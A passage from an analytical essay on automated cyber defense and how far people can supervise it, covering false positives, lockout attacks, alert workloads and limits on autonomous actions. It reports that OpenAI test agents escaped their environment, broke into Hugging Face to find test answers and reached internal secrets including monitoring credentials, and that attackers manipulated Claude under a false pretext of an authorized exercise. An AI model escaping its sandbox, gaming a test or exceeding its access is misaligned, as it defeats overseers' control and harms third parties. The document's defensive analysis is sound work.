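Vendors have also been looking for less disruptive responses. *Automatic attack disruption* (AvivSharon, 2025) announced a form of containment for critical machines that, according to Microsoft, blocks the spread of an attack without lost productivity. Another Microsoft feature, predictive shielding, tries to predict the attacker's next step and restricts the accounts or machines involved. Microsoft presents this as a way to restore defenders' speed advantage. Because the prediction may be wrong, the restrictions need to be mild enough that a mistake does little harm.

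### When defenses disable healthy machines

On 21 April 2010, an update caused McAfee's antivirus software to misidentify svchost.exe, an essential part of Windows XP, as a virus. This false positive was repeated on every machine with the same file. The software removed the file, as it would have removed a real virus, and the affected computers lost their network connections or kept restarting. The Associated Press reported that some hospitals in Rhode Island stopped treating emergency patients who did not have serious injuries.

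The CrowdStrike outage of 19 July 2024 was much larger, but its cause was a faulty update rather than a response to an intrusion. CrowdStrike's security software runs deep inside Windows. The company sent out new detection rules that referred to a 21st input value when the software supplied only 20, so the software read memory it shouldn't have and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, by which time it had disabled about 8.5 million machines, according to Microsoft's estimate. Many could not start normally to download the correction, so someone had to repair them by hand.

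The CrowdStrike outage still matters for automated response because the same kind of software isolates machines and stops programs. That software has enough access to disable millions of computers within about an hour, and an owner can't rely on undoing an action if the machine no longer starts. After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing such updates in stages.

Flood defenses can also make an attack worse. On 30 July 2024, a DDoS attack on Microsoft's cloud service Azure set off the company's automatic protection. According to a Microsoft statement quoted by The Stack, an error in the defenses "amplified the impact of the attack rather than mitigating it". Some customers had trouble connecting for almost eight hours. Most of the floods Cloudflare counts end within ten minutes.

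An automated response can be correct and still set off a false alarm among the people who are supposed to supervise it. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) recounts an incident from spring 2025 that Marcio Enriquez, a student at the SANS Institute, a security training organization, described in a research paper. An employee typed a password into a fraudulent website. Within minutes, Defender correctly disabled the account, forced a password reset and restricted logins on several machines. The analysts didn't know Defender had done this, so when they saw restrictions spreading across the network, they thought an attacker was behind them and called in the company's security leadership.

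### When attackers use the defenses

An attacker who knows what triggers a response can sometimes trigger it on purpose. In 1998, the security researchers Thomas Ptacek and Timothy Newsham warned that anyone can forge the source address on an internet packet, so a system that automatically blocks attackers can end up blocking whomever the attacker chooses to imitate.

In October 2024, an attacker did this to Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, by sending scans that falsely appeared to come from its relays, the volunteer-run machines that pass its traffic along. Automated systems sent complaints to the companies hosting the relays, and the Tor Project reported that some relays went offline temporarily.

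Some ordinary flooding attacks also use forged addresses. In a DNS amplification attack, the attacker sends small requests to servers that look up internet addresses and forges the victim's address as the sender. The servers send their much longer replies to the victim. Cloudflare recorded a 215% increase in these attacks in the third quarter of 2026. A server that automatically blocks the apparent sender will block the victim, while the victim may lose a service it needs if it blocks the servers.

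A defender can avoid much of this by blocking an address only after completing a two-way exchange with it. An attacker who forges an address normally doesn't see the reply, so can't complete the exchange. A completed exchange still shows only which machine is at the other end, and that machine may belong to another victim.

Account lockouts have a similar weakness. Many companies lock an account after several wrong passwords to stop people from guessing. Liu, Squires and colleagues explain in *Account Lockouts* that an attacker can work out a username from an email address and then enter wrong passwords until the account locks. The Conficker worm, which began spreading in 2008, locked many people out of their accounts as a side effect of guessing passwords.

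Enriquez tested whether an attacker could do something similar with Defender. He built a lab network with 18 users and imitated an intruder working by hand under several of their accounts. According to CSO Online, Defender responded by disabling all 18 accounts, including the local domain administrator's, and nobody could use the domain.

Microsoft's 99% precision does not protect against this failure, because the alarms were correct. An intruder, or a convincing imitation of one, was using the accounts. The threshold rule also fails because it assumes that responding to a real attack prevents damage, whereas here the response itself caused the damage.

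The experiment was limited to a small network, and an attacker who already controls several accounts can do plenty of harm without exploiting Defender. The trick would be most useful for causing an outage or locking out the administrators who might respond. Johannes Ullrich, the institute's dean of research, said attackers could use the feature to lock out administrators if companies left it unconfigured.

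Microsoft did not comment on the paper, but it told CSO Online that turning the feature off "materially increases risk" and that customers can exclude particular accounts and reverse any action. Reversing an action requires an administrator whose own account still works, so it seems wise to exclude at least one emergency account. Microsoft's documentation generally advises against exclusions because they weaken the protection, and the feature would not automatically contain an intruder who stole the emergency account.

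Attackers can also use internal tools that aren't meant for defense. In October 2026, thieves took about $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that the company's investigation found they had used a tampered software download and a fake recruitment process. They then used Binance's own AI tools to help reach the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets.

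The theft wasn't a failure of automated defense, because those tools weren't responding to an intrusion, but defensive agents carry a similar risk. An agent that can investigate and isolate any machine in a company needs at least as much access as a tool like Binance's, and an attacker who takes control of the agent gets that access too.

The theft also shows how much a simple automatic response might be worth. Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) reports that the unauthorized withdrawals continued for nearly four hours, an average of more than $26 million a minute. If pausing withdrawals for ten minutes had cost Binance $5 million (an invented figure), the threshold rule would have justified a pause once the chance of theft passed 2%.

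## What can a human still supervise at machine speed?

Nobody can approve a response to an attack that is over in half a minute. Most intrusions last much longer, though, and people can decide beforehand what defensive software may do during the fast parts. How much people can supervise depends on how long an attack takes and how long a person needs to judge it.

### How fast are attacks?

Slammer, a 2003 worm that exploited a flaw DARPA recreated for its first contest, is still the clearest case of an attack too fast for people. A team led by the internet researcher David Moore found that the number of infected machines at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, the number would have grown about 130-fold while an operator spent one minute reading an alert. Slammer was also simple to block because it fit into one small packet addressed to one port (a numbered channel for a particular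 service). Network operators contained it by closing that port. A firewall rule written a week earlier would have worked just as well, without anyone on duty during the attack.

Traffic floods are about as fast, and the record one in late 2025 lasted only 35 seconds. According to Cloudflare, 71% of web-request floods in the third quarter of 2025 ended in under ten minutes. Cloudflare counted nearly 69% fewer floods above one terabit per second in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while small floods of under ten minutes rose by 208%. Small floods can still take down a small website, since Cloudflare puts the traffic needed to overwhelm a server at about a ten-thousandth of a terabit per second.

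Intruders who break into a network are usually slower. The security company CrowdStrike measures breakout time, the interval between an intruder's first access and the first move to another machine. For criminal groups in 2025, CrowdStrike (2026) put the average at 29 minutes and the fastest case at 27 seconds. An analyst who sees the alert at once and needs ten minutes to deal with it would finish before the average intruder reaches another machine, but too late to stop the fastest.

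Some criminals specialize in breaking into networks and then hand their access to others, such as ransomware gangs. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's incident-response company Mandiant, reports that the median time from break-in to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. This hand-off can be complete before the second group has done anything, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds that this division of labor appeared in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations.

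Mandiant found that intruders had been inside networks for a median of 14 days before anyone detected them, and 122 days in espionage cases. A faster response wouldn't have helped during that time, because nothing had triggered an alarm.

The time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first use in an attack is also shrinking. The Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker cited in a May 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, shows the average falling below one month in 2025 and below one day in 2026, and projects one minute by 2028. Kutscher gives an average of minus seven days for 2025, because attackers often used a flaw before its patch came out. The two figures are measured from different starting points, and both cover only flaws that somebody exploited. Installing patches faster can't prevent attacks that happen before a patch exists, although a cyber reasoning system might write one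 if it found the flaw first.

### An AI intruder that took four days

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a state-linked group had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organizations, disguising the requests as part of an authorized defensive exercise. Burak Oktenli, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, notes that the model did most of the work and people intervened at only a handful of decision points.

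In July 2026, OpenAI models carried out an intrusion without human direction. OpenAI was testing how well the models could exploit software flaws when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to 9–13 July and reports 17,600 actions, most of which failed.

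That works out at just under three actions a minute. If each had needed ten minutes of a person's attention, Hugging Face would have needed 27 analysts on duty at all times for four and a half days. But a defender only had to recognize the intrusion once. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* reports that the agent took about 13 hours to get from one machine to control of several clusters, or groups of linked servers. That isn't unusually fast, since some ransomware gangs need only hours without AI, according to Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents*.

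Hugging Face's AI had connected the warning signs, but Hatagale reports that the system failed to raise the alert's priority and page the on-call team. The intruder spread over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious alarm reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI's staff had much longer to respond. A monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents on 27 June, twelve days before the attack on Hugging Face began. On-call staff traced the activity to an improvised message board that agents were using to move through the network, and decided that the test didn't need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a month earlier, another team had seen agents using the board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI concedes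 that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response, though they must have looked less obvious at the time.

"Machine speed" therefore describes some attacks and some steps within others. A slow intrusion can still end in a fast step, as the months-long one in Poland did when the wiper started.

### How many alerts can people handle?

Many companies have a security operations center, a team that monitors security alerts, often around the clock. In a 2023 survey by the security vendor Vectra AI, these teams reported an average of 4,484 alerts a day, or about three a minute, and analysts said they couldn't deal with 67% of them. Vectra sells software that sorts alerts, so it has a reason to publicize the problem, but Microsoft also reports that 42% of alerts go uninvestigated.

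Most security alarms turn out to be harmless. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Bushra Alahmadi, Louise Axon and Ivan Martinovic surveyed and interviewed people who work in security operations centers. Participants attributed most false alarms to "benign triggers", in which the detector correctly flags what it was built to detect but the activity has an innocent explanation, such as an administrator scanning the network. Often only someone who knows the company can tell this activity from an attack, and asking around takes time.

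Suppose that a center receives one alert a minute and that an analyst needs ten minutes for each. Every minute then brings

1 alert × 10 minutes = 10 analyst-minutes of work

which keeps ten analysts fully occupied. Ten aren't quite enough, because alerts come in clumps and nobody can use a quiet spell to work on alerts that haven't arrived yet. The standard formula for call centers, which assumes that alerts arrive at random and that some take longer than others, gives these waits:

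| Analysts on duty | Share of time busy | Average wait before anyone looks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | Keeps growing |
| 11 | 91% | 6.8 minutes |
| 12 | 83% | 2.2 minutes |
| 13 | 77% | 57 seconds |
| 15 | 67% | 12 seconds |

Keeping 12 seats filled day and night takes about 50 employees on 40-hour weeks. Hiring more people shortens the wait but not the ten minutes of work. Even with unlimited staff, this center would be too slow to stop an intruder from breaking out in 27 seconds.

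A sudden surge is worse. With 12 analysts on duty, two are free on average, and together they can clear one extra alert every five minutes. If an attacker sets off 60 extra alerts at once, the backlog takes about five hours to clear. Setting them off may take the attacker little effort, because failed attempts raise alarms too. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face describing the successful path as hidden in the noise of thousands of failed ones. Real centers handle urgent alerts first, which helps as long as the software ranks them correctly.

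Analysts can also keep up by spending less time on each alert. Ten analysts can spend two minutes on each alert if five arrive per minute, but only six seconds if 100 do.

### Why watching is hard

Attention also fades. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report the occasional jump of twice the usual distance. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half hour.

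People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. In a study published in 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered pictures for a target, much as screeners search luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Real attacks may be about that rare among security alerts. If 1% of alerts are real, as in the earlier base-rate example, an analyst who handles 48 per shift sees a real attack about once every two shifts, and could be right 99% of the time by dismissing every alert.

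Automation bias, which helped to bring down the British Tornado, is another source of mistakes. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task, and gave some of them a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid missed an event, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. Some also followed the aid's wrong advice when instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it. Students in a laboratory have less at stake than analysts, but a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found the same bias in experts and concluded that training couldn't reliably prevent it.

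### When approval becomes a signature

The Cipher Brief article argues that human reviewers may add little safety unless they redo the software's work, which would cancel most of its speed. Under pressure, it argues, reviewers come to approve the software's work without checking it, so human approval delays the response without protecting the organization.

Human supervision can fail because the supervisor lacks skill, not just time, as happened in a case that involved no AI. Microsoft used engineers in China to maintain US government cloud systems and, to satisfy Pentagon rules, hired American "digital escorts" to enter the engineers' changes. ProPublica reported in 2025 that the escorts often didn't understand what they were entering. An extra hour per change would hardly have helped them, whereas an overloaded analyst has the skill to judge a change but not the time. Both kinds of approval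 look the same in the log, but an organization has to fix the two problems differently.

The article accepts that human reviewers catch errors AI is bad at recognizing, and that their corrections help improve the system. But the reviewers who caught so many bad AI patches for Zhang and colleagues had roughly 45 minutes per patch, and with only six seconds they would presumably have approved nearly all the bad ones.

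The article also predicts that AI errors will become rarer. Wolfe's results suggest that reviewers would then miss a larger share of the remaining errors, though the total number missed could still fall. If people reviewed the software's decisions the way they searched those pictures, uncaught errors would make up 3.5% of all decisions when half the decisions were wrong, and 0.3% when 1% were wrong. Most of that improvement would come from the software, though, and the reviewer would contribute less and less.

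An organization can test whether its reviewers catch errors. Airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray screening to see whether the staff notice. A security center could add deliberately wrong recommendations that can't take effect, and count how many its analysts reject. Counting rejections of real recommendations isn't enough, because a low number could mean either that the software is very good or that the analysts aren't paying attention.

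### Deciding before the attack

Yazdinejad and colleagues use the term "governance latency gap" for situations in which safe operation requires action faster than people can judge, authorize or account for it. Oktenli's Modern War Institute article describes a similar gap between the authority a commander holds and the authority a machine exercises before anyone can intervene. In his view, a machine that finishes before a person could have stopped it has in practice acted without authority. This seems too strong, at least for cyber defense. A manager who allowed software to isolate any office laptop did authorize each isolation, though in general terms and well in advance.

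People can set limits in advance on what the software may do. Yazdinejad and colleagues propose an "autonomy envelope" that lists the actions software may take by itself and the equipment it must never change, such as safety controls. It also sets how long an action may last unless a person renews it, and what the software does if its sensors fail. Oktenli adds that a separate mechanism should enforce the limits, preferably with hardware the AI can't control. The attackers in the 2025 case talked Claude out of its own restraint, but a separate permission check with no entry for deleting backups would block that action even if attackers had persuaded the AI to try it.

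A permission list catches forbidden actions but misses harmful combinations of permitted ones. In Enriquez's experiment, Defender was allowed to disable each of the 18 accounts, and disabling all of them shut everyone out. Oktenli argues more generally that checking single steps doesn't reveal where a sequence is heading. Limits therefore need to cover totals as well as individual actions.

**Thresholds that call a person.** In Yazdinejad and colleagues' rule, the software must call a person and restrict what it does if any of these is true:

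time > *T*, or confidence < *C*, or risk > *R*, or effects on outsiders > *X*

where operators and regulators choose the four limits. This catches cases the software recognizes as doubtful or dangerous. It misses confident mistakes, because a fooled detector may report high confidence. It also misses attacks made of small steps. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of a post-mortem on the Hugging Face intrusion, writes for SANS that the agent's early probes individually fell below the thresholds for escalation.

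Lowering the thresholds brings back the queue of actions awaiting human review. If software takes 1,000 actions in an hour and refers 5% of them, the 50 referrals occupy more than eight analysts for that hour. Yazdinejad and colleagues propose measuring both false and missed escalations, which would at least let the operator compare the errors at each setting.

The system also needs a default for when nobody answers. Oktenli wants high-stakes actions, such as a drone strike near civilian infrastructure, to wait for a fixed time and then abort. OpenAI has adopted a similar default for its tests. According to CyberScoop, staff will receive an alert within 30 minutes of a problem, and the work will pause automatically if the problem isn't resolved. Stopping is a safe default for a strike or a test but less safe for a defender, because a wiper keeps destroying files while the software waits.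 A better default for defense would be the mildest response that stops the damage, such as halting one program, with isolation left for a person to approve.

A human can still supervise reversible actions by reviewing them afterward. If software isolates a laptop immediately, the owner loses some working time after a false positive, but a real intruder gains no time from the wait for review. If the software isolates 100 laptops at once and 12 analysts work separately, taking ten minutes per laptop, the last owner waits almost an hour and a half. Some losses also remain after the action is reversed, such as a missed emergency call or a spoiled industrial batch. Time limits help when reviewers are overwhelmed because they lift mistaken restrictions automatically, though they also lift correct ones.

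A person can cap how many machines defensive software may cut off before someone has to review its actions. A cap is the best protection against a detector that makes the same mistake everywhere, as McAfee's did in 2010. With a cap of 20 machines an hour, that error would have disabled 20 machines before a person had to look. The cap has to weight machines by importance, since isolating one domain controller can do more harm than isolating 20 laptops. It also has to apply to all defensive agents together, or ten agents could cut off 200 machines an hour. An attacker who knows the cap can use it up with noisy attacks on unimportant machines and then start the real attack, so the software should still be able to stop individual programs after it reaches the cap.

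A human can still use an off switch to stop a malfunction that lasts long enough to notice, such as Mechanical Phish's mass withdrawal of its patches in 2016. The switch cannot undo completed actions, and Constellation Research points out that people need to see what an agent is doing to know when to use one. The person on duty also needs permission to use it at any hour. SANS reports that the post-mortem calls for named human owners and shutdown authority granted in advance.

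Attackers would like to switch off the defenses too. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents also broke into some of the company's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of its security-monitoring tool. The controls for stopping and monitoring a defensive system should not depend on accounts that an intruder in the same network can reach.

Humans can still review the software's actions afterward. Yazdinejad and colleagues want records that link each event to the data the software received, its assessment, the action it took, and the versions of the model and policy it used. The records should be cryptographically protected against tampering so that an outside reviewer can check them. Review can catch errors that no single alert would reveal, such as a rule that keeps isolating the same department. But it comes too late for the first victims,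 and it is limited to the records that exist. Kutscher describes intruders who stayed for nearly 400 days in networks that typically kept logs for 90 days.

Even this slower work can be too much for people to do by hand. Hugging Face used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and says it finished in hours what would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran an open-weight model on its own machines. SANS says responders also couldn't distinguish scattered test code from real rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence, and rebuilt about a third of the infrastructure from clean copies. A reviewer who depends on AI to read the log needs some way to check its output, such as reading a random sample of the original entries.

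### The Army's "risk continuum"

On 27 April 2026, the US Army brought executives from 14 technology companies to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise on AI in cyber defense. In the scenario, set in 2027, a crisis in the Indo-Pacific had escalated and an enemy was using AI to attack Army networks. The attacks continually changed methods and came faster than human defenders could respond.

Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* reports that the Army is considering a "risk continuum", a policy on when AI agents may act with less human involvement. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, called it a "risk acceptance continuum" and said his staff probably needed to work out what it looks like. Brandon Pugh, the Army secretary's principal cyber advisor, asked whether people should be less involved during a conflict than in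 peacetime. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026) reports that officials said the wargame concerned securing the Army's networks rather than using AI offensively.

The exercise is not evidence that human defenders are too slow, because its scenario assumed they were. Executives made suggestions and officers asked questions, but they did not simulate attacks and responses in detail. The participants included Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and CrowdStrike, which sell AI or security software, though none of the 19 points Eubank took away for consideration was a product. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) says that the service aims to begin trials of promising tools within 30 to 90 days, so the tools may arrive before the policy is ready.

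A continuum is sensible if it follows the right variable. Whether it is wartime or peacetime is a poor guide to how fast a defense must respond, since a wiper destroys files equally fast in both. War mainly changes the stakes. Losing a network may do far more harm during a battle, which justifies responding to weaker evidence under the threshold rule for acting at once. But wrongly cutting off a unit under fire also does more harm, so the rule could require either weaker or stronger evidence, depending on the system.

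Someone also has to decide when to change the setting and when to change it back. Patriot crews in 2003 were set up for heavy missile raids that never came. A wartime setting for cyber defense could expire after a day or two unless a named officer renewed it, so someone would have to check whether the attacks were still too numerous or too fast for people to handle.

### Who answers for an action nobody approved?

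Suppose defensive software wrongly isolates a hospital's laboratory system at three in the morning, without any employee choosing to do it. Yazdinejad and colleagues say responsibility in such cases spreads across designers, operators, vendors and owners, which describes the problem but doesn't settle who should be held responsible. The Cipher Brief article puts more of the responsibility on the people who decided what the system could do, including its developers, testers and the commanders who set its authority.

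Responsibility can largely follow the limits set in advance. If the isolation was within those limits, the manager who approved them should answer for including a laboratory system. If the software exceeded them, or its false-positive rate was much worse than the vendor had claimed, the vendor should answer. The analyst on duty is responsible for ignoring a clear warning only if the analyst had the time and authority to act on it. OpenAI's on-call staff in June had at least the time. An analyst who learned of the isolation after it happened had no time to prevent it, but may still be responsible for leaving the laboratory offline until breakfast.

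Without such an arrangement, blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest person, even one who had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone". Nominal approval makes this more likely because it records a person as having approved a decision they had no real chance to judge.

The EU's NIS2 directive on cybersecurity already places part of the responsibility on management. Managers of important companies must approve security measures and oversee how staff carry them out, and national law must allow managers to be held liable if the company breaks these rules. The directive doesn't make directors liable for every mistaken isolation, but it makes it harder for a board to say that the software decided, provided the records show which limits were in force at the time and who approved them.

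## Does defense of one's own network qualify for the exception?

Of four common actions inside a defender's own network, only filtering a traffic flood comes close to meeting all six conditions that justify the point-defense exception. Isolating a machine or account meets them in some situations. Patching running software and changing the settings of physical equipment usually don't.

The exception has no legal bearing on any of the four, because the Department of Defense's directive doesn't cover cyber capabilities or autonomous systems that aren't weapons, which would include software that disconnects a laptop. A comparison with Phalanx can still show whether the reasons for letting it fire by itself also hold for defensive software.

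| Condition | Filtering a flood | Isolating a machine or account | Patching running software | Changing equipment settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time to approve each action | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely | Rarely |
| Limited area and duration | Yes | Yes, if people set the limits | Area only | No |
| Reliably recognizable target | Mostly | Malware often, stolen accounts seldom | The flaw, yes | No |
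| Supervisor can stop it in time | Usually | On office machines | If the old version is ready | Seldom |
| Effects confined to the threat | Nearly | No | No | No |
| Realistic tests | Yes | In part | In part | Hardly any |

### Floods, machines and patches

A flood can be over before anyone has read the alert. A filter also has limited reach, because it sits where traffic enters the defender's network and its rules can expire automatically. Floods are a little hard to recognize, because the harmless event most like one is a rush of real customers, such as when concert tickets go on sale, and floods of web requests can imitate that quite well. A filter that mistakes such a rush for a flood turns paying customers away until someone deletes the rule, but most websites can survive that for a few minutes. Cloudflare's filters handle almost 200,000 floods a day, so they are tested against more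 real attacks in an afternoon than Phalanx has been since 1980.

Isolation is a mixed case because the attacks vary. A wiper or a very fast intruder leaves no time for approval, but the average criminal intruder leaves enough. Decoy files identify a wiper well, since hardly any legitimate program has a reason to overwrite them, but a login with a stolen password looks like any other login. People can set a time limit and cap the number of machines isolated. An office worker can wait for an analyst to reverse a mistake, while a hospital laboratory may not be able to. Microsoft tests its detectors for false alarms, but Enriquez's lockout experiment suggests that deliberate attempts to trigger a response get less testing.

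Isolation affects the defender as well as the threat. Phalanx can destroy a missile without touching the ship because the two are separate. An intruder works through the defender's own machines and accounts, so the software can stop the intruder only by denying the defender the use of some of them. Isolation is closer to damage control on a warship, in which the crew shuts a watertight door to keep flooding from spreading, even if some of them are on the flooded side.

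A patch targets a flaw, and a cyber reasoning system can prove that the flaw exists by triggering it. That is better evidence than Patriot had about the Tornado. Choosing the right fix is harder, since a patch can pass every test and still be wrong. A patch also stays in place until someone removes it, and it changes the program for everyone who uses it. A supervisor can restore the old version, but that doesn't repair the data the patched version wrote. If the faulty libavif patch had run in a photo archive, every picture saved while it was in place would still have the wrong colors at its edges.

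Speed seldom justifies the risk of installing a patch before anyone has read it, because a defender can usually filter out the attack or stop the program while someone reviews the patch. Automatic patching is easiest to justify when the program has to keep running and no filter can pick out the attack.

### The substation

In Yazdinejad and colleagues' substation scenario, the software may cut off part of the data network by itself, but only people may change the protection relays' settings or operate the physical switches.

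The paper's reason for speed is that isolating a compromised substation can prevent cascading failures. "Isolating" presumably means cutting the substation's data links while the electricity keeps flowing, because disconnecting it from the power lines would be physical switching, which the paper reserves for people. But a cascading failure is electrical. One line shuts down, its load moves to other lines, and those overload in turn. Cutting the data links keeps further commands out but doesn't relieve a line that is already overloaded.

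Protection relays already handle the electrical part at machine speed. A relay measures the current and voltage on a line and, if it detects a fault such as a short circuit, opens a circuit breaker, typically within about a tenth of a second. The relay is a better counterpart to Phalanx than the cyber defense software because it guards one piece of equipment, responds to a physical quantity and must act before a person could approve the action. It can also be wrong. During the North American blackout of August 2003, which hit about 50 million people, a relay misidentified heavy load on an Ohio line as a fault and disconnected the line, and the failure then spread out of control.

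Defensive software has the narrower task of stopping a malicious command before it reaches the equipment. Milliseconds matter here, but the software may be unable to recognize the command as malicious. In December 2015, intruders in Ukraine cut power to about 225,000 customers by opening breakers remotely. They did this partly by taking over the grid operators' own workstations, so those commands came from legitimate computers in the correct format.

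A limit on the number of breaker commands might have worked better than a judgment about who was sending them. If the software had held every command after the fifth breaker in an hour until a second person confirmed it, the intruders would have caused a much smaller outage, and the software would not have had to identify them. But in an emergency, operators may need to disconnect many customers quickly to save the rest of the grid, so the limit needs an override, which an intruder will look for.

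Even cutting the data link has physical consequences, because operators can no longer monitor the substation or control it remotely. The 2003 blackout grew partly because an alarm system in an Ohio control room had failed without the operators' knowledge. Yazdinejad and colleagues permit isolation because they treat it as a network-level action, which seems too simple. Isolation looks acceptable if the substation can run safely by itself for a set time, say 30 minutes, and someone can get there within that time. In Ukraine, the utilities restored power within hours because crews could drive to the substations and close the breakers by hand.

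Changing a relay's settings fails nearly every condition. If the software raises the current at which the relay trips, a real fault can burn the equipment, and if it lowers that current, customers lose power under ordinary load. Either mistake can push load onto neighboring lines before a supervisor reacts, and no utility will rehearse it on a live grid. The paper bans such automatic changes "except under emergency authority" but doesn't specify who grants that authority. If a person must grant it, the software has to wait for that person, but if the software can declare the emergency itself, an attacker can trigger the changes by staging one.

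### The case for more latitude than Phalanx has

An opinion article in The Cipher Brief argues that autonomy is easier to accept in cyber defense than in weapons, because a failure means "a compromised network rather than a destroyed building". It calls for rules that sort actions by whether people can reverse them, whether their effects stay contained and how broad the consequences are. Under such rules, patching an isolated system would need far less human control than a lethal strike.

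This is persuasive for office networks. Nobody fires a weapon, and an analyst can reconnect a laptop, whereas nothing could undo the Patriot launches of 2003. A company that installs isolation software also accepts that it will sometimes cut off a healthy machine in return for protecting the others, while the Tornado's crew had not agreed to the risk from the battery that shot them down. But the owner can accept only its own losses, and a hospital's patients haven't agreed to anything and probably don't know the software exists.

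Defensive errors rarely kill anyone, but deaths are hard to rule out. In September 2020, ransomware disabled systems at Düsseldorf's university hospital, and an ambulance had to take a critically ill woman to another city, where she died. Prosecutors later concluded that she would probably have died anyway. A defensive system that isolated the same hospital systems because of a false positive could also have forced the ambulance to divert.

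Even for weapons, the Department of Defense defines minimizing failure as reducing the risk to an acceptable level, and not as avoiding all risk by never engaging a target. Defensive software also needs to be allowed some risk of error, because an owner who tolerated no false positives would have to turn off most of the protection.

### The case against

An intruder with a stolen password can look like an employee for months, whereas a radar operator who mistakes a missile for an aircraft usually realizes it quickly, because every second of flight adds evidence. But point defenses are less reliable than this comparison suggests. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, cites the Patriot shootdowns as evidence that experience with highly automated combat systems "has not always been positive". Defensive software also doesn't always need to know who is acting, since overwriting thousands of files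 does the same harm whether an intruder or a confused employee does it. And the intruders who are hardest to recognize tend to move slowly, which leaves time for an analyst to respond. The objection that intruders are hard to recognize still holds when one uses a stolen account to reach a second machine in under a minute.

A ship's hull marks a clear boundary, but a company's network runs through employees' homes, rented cloud servers and suppliers' connections. The owner can set a boundary by listing machines and accounts and allowing the software to act only on those. However, lists go out of date, and a listed machine, such as a login server shared with a subsidiary, may also serve people outside the company.

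The scale of a possible error is more worrying. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, notes that a malfunctioning autonomous weapon could keep hitting the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and that every weapon of the same type might fail in the same way at once. Security software has no built-in limit like ammunition, and a popular product runs on millions of machines. A cap on isolations sets a limit, but each cap protects only one customer. If 10,000 customers each allow 20 isolations an hour, one bad detection rule can still cut off 200,000 machines in the first hour. The vendor therefore also has to release new rules in stages.

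An owner can limit the spread of any one mistake by using several vendors' products, but systems from different suppliers can interact in ways nobody planned. Vignard explains this drawback in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. Her example is two online booksellers whose pricing programs kept reacting to each other until a biology textbook that normally sold for under $40 cost more than $23 million. In a network, one product might isolate a busy server, another might move the server's work to a backup, and the first might then flag the surge on the backup as an attack.

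Scharre said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that military systems could escalate in a similar way into a "flash war". Inside one organization, the likely result is only an outage, because the owner controls both products and can switch either off. But each vendor tests mainly its own product, so the owner has to test the combination.

Vignard also warns against assuming that cyber operations can't kill, since the Stuxnet malware destroyed centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site. Stuxnet was an attack, but defensive software with access to similar controllers could do similar damage by mistake. An owner can exempt machines on which lives depend from automatic isolation, if the owner can find them all. Some can be hard to recognize, such as a scheduling server that a surgical team uses to look up the next patient.

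An attacker can often buy the same security product as the victim, install it in a lab and find out what sets it off, which is much harder to do with Phalanx. One remedy is to keep the software's response mild, so that an attacker gains little by provoking it. Making the software less predictable is a worse remedy because, as Vignard points out, people who get used to surprising moves from an AI system lose one way of noticing that someone has tampered with it.

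Testing is also harder when the product keeps changing. The Navy can test a gun and then leave its software unchanged for months, whereas security companies may change their detection rules several times a day. The Department of Defense requires further tests when changes to a weapon's software create new or revised operating states, and a security product that had to wait for full military trials after every update would always be out of date. Software that keeps learning after its release is even harder to test, because its behavior can change without any update.

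An owner can avoid much of this problem by separating detection from action. The detection rules can change every hour, as long as the permitted actions, the cap and the time limits change only after someone has tested the new version. A bad rule can then trigger only an action that people have already tested, on a limited number of machines. This wouldn't have prevented the CrowdStrike outage, in which new rules crashed the machines directly, so vendors have to test the rules too, though the tests can be simpler.

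### Is this a weapons question at all?

Vignard and Scharre both report that the Pentagon left cyber out of its directive for practical reasons, although Scharre may have been one of Vignard's sources. Vignard still advises governments to keep talks on autonomous weapons separate from talks on cyber security. Cyber operations raise questions that physical weapons don't, such as what counts as territory or as an armed attack.

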